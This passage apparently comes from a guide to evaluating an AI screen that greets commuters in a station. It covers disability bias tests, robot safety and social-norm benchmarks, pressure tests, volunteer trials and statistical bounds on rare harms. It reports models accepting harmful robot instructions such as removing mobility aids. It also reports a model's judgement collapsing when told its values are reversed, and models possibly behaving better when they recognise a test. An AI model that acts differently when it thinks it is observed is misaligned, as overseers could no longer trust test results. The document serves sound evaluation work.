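The model greeted the woman in 72 per cent of the standing versions and 63 per cent of the wheelchair versions, which looks like a small difference. It treated the two versions differently in only 30 pairs, but in 24 of those it greeted only the standing woman. If the wheelchair made no difference, a split that uneven would turn up about once in 700 tests. Models sometimes answer differently when they get the same picture twice, but those differences should favour each version equally often.

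Changing only one trait is hard, because an image editor that adds a wheelchair may also change the woman's expression. Sitting also puts her below the height limit in the draft rules, so the operator should switch the limit off to see what the model does without it. The same method can test whether the model recognises interest. If the woman looks at the screen in one picture and at the departure board above it in the other, a good model should treat the two differently.

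Azeem, Hundt and colleagues ran a text version of this test in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). In one task, the prompt described a museum worker whose job was to tell people interesting facts. The worker saw two people, such as a blind person and a nondisabled one, and the model completed a sentence about whom to approach first. The team swapped the order of the two people and averaged the results, since a model may favour whoever is named first.

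On average, GPT-3.5 gave disabled people a 37-point higher probability of being approached than nondisabled people, while Mistral 7B favoured nondisabled people by 24 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured women over men by 25 points, and American, British and Australian people over other nationalities by 38 points. Mistral 7B's gaps for gender and nationality were 3 points or less. Replacing one model with another could therefore reverse who gets picked, even with the same instructions, so operators should rerun the test after each replacement.

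Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better. The study can show whom a model would approach, but not whether it should have approached anyone, because the models had to choose one of the two people and the text gave no sign of whether either wanted company.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

The ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues released with their method for generating robot constitutions, pairs situations with instructions. A model judges whether each instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with human raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed 83.6 per cent of the time without a constitution. The constitution that did best overall raised this to 87.7 per cent, but was about 300,000 characters long. In one item, which is fairly similar to the station hall case, a recycling robot at a public bin is told to ignore a curious child and crush the rubbish.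 But the child has come to watch the robot, so the item doesn't test whether a robot should approach a child.

Later versions of ASIMOV also focus on physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used ASIMOV-2.0 to test whether models could identify the most likely injury in short scenarios. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 per cent on written scenarios, but GPT-5 scored 40 points lower on video. Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it covers refusing unsafe actions and asking a human for help when unsure. Parada gives no scores.

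*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's newest robot model stops a humanoid when a person is near and lets it resume once the area is clear. This is sensible in a factory, but the robot in Macau also stopped near someone and still frightened her. Newer work still focuses on hazards, including the 1,632 tasks published in November in *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

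*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to manners, using 1,853 questions about first-person videos of people interacting. The model is given frames from a video and five possible next actions, and has to choose the most appropriate action and the best reason for it. The norms include privacy, politeness and personal space. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the models tested, getting both answers right 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for people.

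Newer models do better, though the comparison is rough. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reran 543 of the questions, all with other people in view, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.9 per cent. When the researchers replaced "none of the above" with something another person in the video was doing, Gemini chose that option about half the time and its score fell to 32.4 per cent. When they used an action from an unrelated video instead, the score fell only to 62.6 per cent. A model with this weakness might copy a charity canvasser who is stopping people in the hall, so the test scenes should include canvassers and buskers.

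EgoNormia provides little evidence about uninvited contact because the people in its videos are already interacting. It also covers what a person should do, and passers-by may accept things from a person that they would dislike from a screen.

Picking a polite action from a list doesn't show that a model will act politely when it has a job to do. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro ordinary goals in 550 simulated scenes. The models could reach each goal with or without breaking a social norm, such as walking up to someone before talking to them or not interrupting people. They reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Telling the models the broad category of norm raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and telling them the exact rule raised it to 63.8 per cent.

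This is the most useful of these results for an operator. It suggests that written rules change what a model does, although the models still broke a rule they had just received in over a third of trials. *NormGym* (2026) provides similar evidence. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its tasks but met the test's combined standard for completing the task and following the norm in only 55.3 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for people. A language model that knew the norms beforehand reached 90.7 per cent. In NormAct, however, the goal always comes from the instructions, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would recognise that it has no reason to talk to anyone.

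### Asking for ruder remarks

Sometimes the operator wants the model to break the rules. An operator-pressure test uses the same scenes throughout and makes the instructions worse in steps. The first instruction might be "greet people warmly", followed by "be cheekier", "comment on their bodies", "pick nervous people, because they react best" and "if somebody says no, try again". At each step, the tester counts the scenes in which the model breaks a rule. Testers should use only pictures and volunteers, not passers-by.

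Sermanet and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which they told Gemini 1.5 Pro that its sense of good and bad was reversed. Its agreement with human raters fell from 83.6 to 33.6 per cent, but with the long constitution it fell only from 87.7 to 80.9 per cent. Short appeals to good character worked less well, which favours specific rules such as a limit on volume. However, the same prompt also told the model to follow any constitution it had strictly, an instruction that an operator who wanted ruder jokes would be unlikely to include.

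Azeem and colleagues also tested whether language models would accept harmful instructions for a robot. Every model they tried failed, and the accepted instructions included taking away people's mobility aids.

A model may also behave better when it detects a test. It might refuse to insult a woman shown alone in a tidy picture of an empty hall, because the picture looks like a test, yet comply in the station. Sermanet and colleagues found a hint that framing matters when they had Gemini check dangerous driving commands in seven situations. Gemini was already reasoning step by step, and adding a reminder that the situation was real raised its score from 86 to 100 per cent. However, the reminder also included a warning about attempts to persuade it otherwise, so the cause is unclear.

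An operator can make tests harder to recognise by using stills from the station's own camera, including many in which little happens. Running the same scenes with and without a line that calls them an exercise would show whether that line changes the AI's answers. Once the screen is in public use, the operator should also keep the text of a random sample of the AI's remarks, without pictures, grade them, and compare the grades with those from the tests. If sensitive remarks are more common in the hall than in the tests, the tests were too easy to recognise or missed something about the place.

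### Simulated crowds and paid volunteers

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, describes a move from fixed questions towards interactive simulation. In a simulated hall, an operator can send 50,000 virtual commuters past the screen's software in an afternoon. The programmer decides which of them want a greeting, so the count of unwanted greetings is exact. Simulation is a good way to check that the daily limit holds, or to see what the screen does when two people refuse at once.

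A simulation can't show how many real people want a greeting, because the programmer supplied that number. The operator should try several values. With the detector from the base-rate example, 8 per cent of greetings are welcome if one commuter in 100 wants one, 22 per cent if three do and 50 per cent if ten do. If the case for the screen depends on ten in 100 wanting a greeting, the operator needs evidence from a real station that this many do.

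Paid volunteers can refuse the screen repeatedly, which no passer-by should have to do. Twenty volunteers could each refuse 15 times, by saying no, raising a palm, turning away or walking off, while a tester measures how long the screen takes to go quiet. The tester should report the slowest withdrawals as well as the average. The group should include blind people, wheelchair users and people whose speech is often misunderstood by software. They should know what the study involves but not on which walks across the hall the screen will greet them, so that some surprise remains.

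The participants' opinions are less useful than the timings, because people who have agreed to be greeted and are paid for it aren't rushing to catch a train, as a real passer-by might be.

### Trials in a working station

A field trial should begin with a few greetings at quiet hours, while a member of staff with a stop switch watches. Each half hour, the operator could choose at random between a silent screen, a talking screen and a member of staff who offers the same greeting from the same spot. If fewer people use that side of the hall while the screen talks, some are probably avoiding it. The periods with the member of staff would provide the missing comparison between a machine and a tactful person.

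Short exit interviews make the machine look better than it is, because people who hurry away are hard to catch. Suppose the screen greets 100 people, of whom 30 stop and 70 walk on. Interviewers speak to 20 of those who stopped, and 18 were pleased. They catch only five of those who walked on, and one was pleased. The raw result is 19 pleased out of 25, or 76 per cent. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives a very different answer:

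30 × 18/20 + 70 × 1/5 = 41 pleased out of 100

Even 41 may be too high, because the five people the interviewers stopped were probably not the ones who left fastest. An interviewer is also a stranger approaching people uninvited. Posters on the platforms with one question and a phone number would reach some of the people who fled, without stopping them a second time.

### What a clean record shows

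A trial of a few hundred people says little about harm that is rare but serious, such as a fall or a panic attack. If the true rate of serious incidents is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* separate encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a trial of 300 encounters produces no serious incident, the operator can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1 per cent. In a hall with 10,000 encounters a month, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 100 serious incidents a month. The true rate may well be zero, but the trial is too small to rule out an unacceptable one.

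| Encounters without a serious incident | 95% upper bound | What the bound allows at 10,000 encounters a month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a month |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 a month |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a month |
| 360,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 a year |

That hall would need three years to reach the last row. A single incident raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one incident in 300 encounters is compatible with a rate as high as 1.6 per cent.

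The formula is valid only if someone notices every incident. If a woman has a panic attack on the platform, where the staff in the hall can't see her, the incident isn't recorded. If staff notice only half of all incidents, the true bound is twice as high. The encounters also have to be independent, which they aren't if the same commuters pass every day.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 1 per cent of the people greeted are wheelchair users, 300 encounters include about three of them. By the exact formula, three encounters without serious harm are compatible with a serious harm rate of up to 63 per cent. A good overall record is therefore almost no evidence about the people for whom a greeting may be most dangerous, so volunteers from those groups are especially important. The record is also weaker evidence about a new model, which may behave differently.

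### Strangers who never enrolled

An operator has to expose about 30,000 strangers to the behaviour to show that serious harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, about three of these strangers, none of whom agreed to take part, will be seriously harmed during the trial.

One defence of a trial is that an operator who skips it and opens the installation exposes the same strangers with nobody measuring the effects. That is a good reason to prefer a trial to an unmonitored opening, but it doesn't show that either should happen. Researchers can also argue, as in the Astor Place study, that the risk is minimal. But when a machine is new, the trial is partly meant to find out whether that is true, so the cheaper tests have to provide evidence of it first.

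An operator with no ethics board could appoint an outside reviewer with the power to stop the trial. The reviewer should see the results from pictures, simulations and volunteers before the screen speaks to any stranger. The operator should also keep one entrance free of the screen, agree in advance to compensate anyone who is hurt, and halt the trial at the first serious incident. Azeem and colleagues recommend a similar rule, modelled on test aircraft, in which one dangerous failure is enough to treat a system as unsafe until someone has found and corrected the cause.

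Who benefits from the trial also matters. If the screen tells travellers about cancelled trains, the people who bear the risk of the trial are much like those the screen will later help. A screen that jokes about coats mostly benefits the operator, who could find a willing audience elsewhere. It should be tested on volunteers, or in a gallery where visitors have come to be teased, rather than on 30,000 commuters.
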